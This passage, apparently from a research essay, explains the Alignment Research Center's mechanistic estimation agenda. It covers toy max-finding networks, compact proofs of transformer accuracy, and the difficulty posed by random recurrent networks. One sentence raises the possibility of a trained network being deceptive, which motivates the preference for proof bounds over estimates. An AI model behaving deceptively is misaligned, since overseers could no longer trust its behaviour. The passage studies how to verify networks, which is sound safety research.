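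The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what some of its neurons do. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. A third holds roughly that number minus the latest input, and two others do the same but leave one particular position out of the maximum. Leaving out a position is useful because the maximum falls only if that position held the largest number. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others keeps it at 9. ARC used the same idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

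But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not match to this plan. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC therefore has a partial description of the network but no good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

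ARC asked others to try. To check that a method isn't right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many altered networks. Several readers tried. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network stores the answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest, and that accuracy rises to 100% if all the other numbers are set to zero.

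ARC replied that these findings still had to be turned into an estimate, with the correlations deduced from the weights. The readers had only measured the correlations on examples.

### Proofs of performance

Formal proof is a stricter standard than ARC requires. In 2024 work on compact proofs, which ARC supported, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others used interpretability to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Running the network on every possible input is already a valid proof, but a very long one. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works, so a proof's length and the tightness of its bound together measure how well someone understands the network. The researchers found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

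Their main obstacle was a build-up of small, unstructured errors, similar to what ARC met in the 432-parameter network. Such errors affect proofs more than mechanistic estimates. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by 0.01 in one direction or the other. Without more information about these effects, a proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the wrong way, a total of 1. A mechanistic estimate can presume that they are independent, which gives a typical total of 0.1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails, but according to the estimate the network is almost certainly right.

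The proof's bound, however, holds whatever the leftover effects are, whereas the estimate could be badly wrong if training had correlated them. This possibility matters most for a network that might be deceptive.

### From toy networks to real ones

Wu and colleagues' result depends on large widths, random weights and normally distributed inputs. The width requirement may be the least serious limitation. GPT-3 has 96 layers and passes 12,288 numbers from each layer to the next. This depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 128 is more favourable than in any round of the contest. But GPT-3 is a transformer, and its attention layers multiply activations together in ways that these results don't cover.

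Gaussian inputs are a bigger restriction. Language models take text as input, and nobody can write down the cumulants of text. For intermediate cases, Wu and colleagues mention earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits by giving each class of digit its own means and covariances. They also suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics, where researchers can specify the inputs exactly.

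Random weights are the hardest assumption to drop. Every result above on wide networks relies on different neurons being largely independent, and training coordinates them. ARC plans to divide a trained network into a structured part, which the advice describes, and a random remainder, which the existing methods can handle. It argues for starting with the remainder because interpretability studies often explain part of a behaviour and then run into a mass of messy detail that may or may not matter, with no way to tell which. If researchers could already analyse fully random networks, they could add the structure step by step as training introduces it.

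This is a reasonable order of work, but it assumes that the remainder in a trained network resembles a random network. One person who discussed the contest with ARC expected the errors in trained models to be structured as well, and asked for a round with trained networks. ARC answered that entrants could then fit a predictor offline to many trained networks, which would be hard for mechanistic methods to beat. That is a sensible reason to leave out trained networks, but without them the contest can't test the step that ARC's plan most depends on.

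### Why recurrent networks are a harder test

Random recurrent networks are untrained, yet ARC expects them to be a much harder case than random MLPs. A random MLP has new weights at every layer, while a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. Suppose a signal passes through two weights that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their product averages zero if they are independent, but it is always 1 if they are the same weight. An estimator that assumed independence at every step would therefore repeat this kind of mistake, and the mistakes would add up.

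A large enough recurrent network can carry out any computation by applying the same weights repeatedly, so a random one might happen to run a meaningful program. This is far less likely in a random MLP. Transformers are similar to recurrent networks when they write text, because they apply the same weights to every word and read their own earlier output.

The Alignment Research Center thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks could be a major step towards the full MSP, particularly if advice can be a compressed program with no structure left to exploit.

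A failure would be harder to interpret. If researchers found no algorithm, the cause might be a lack of ideas. If they proved that no efficient estimator could match sampling without advice, they would refute ARC's bolder claim about random programs and rule out the compression route. The main form of the MSP could still be true, because it allows advice about the network's parameters. To refute it, they would need a recurrent network on which sampling beats every mechanistic estimator, whatever advice of the permitted length the estimator receives. A proof would also require a definition of "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't yet have.
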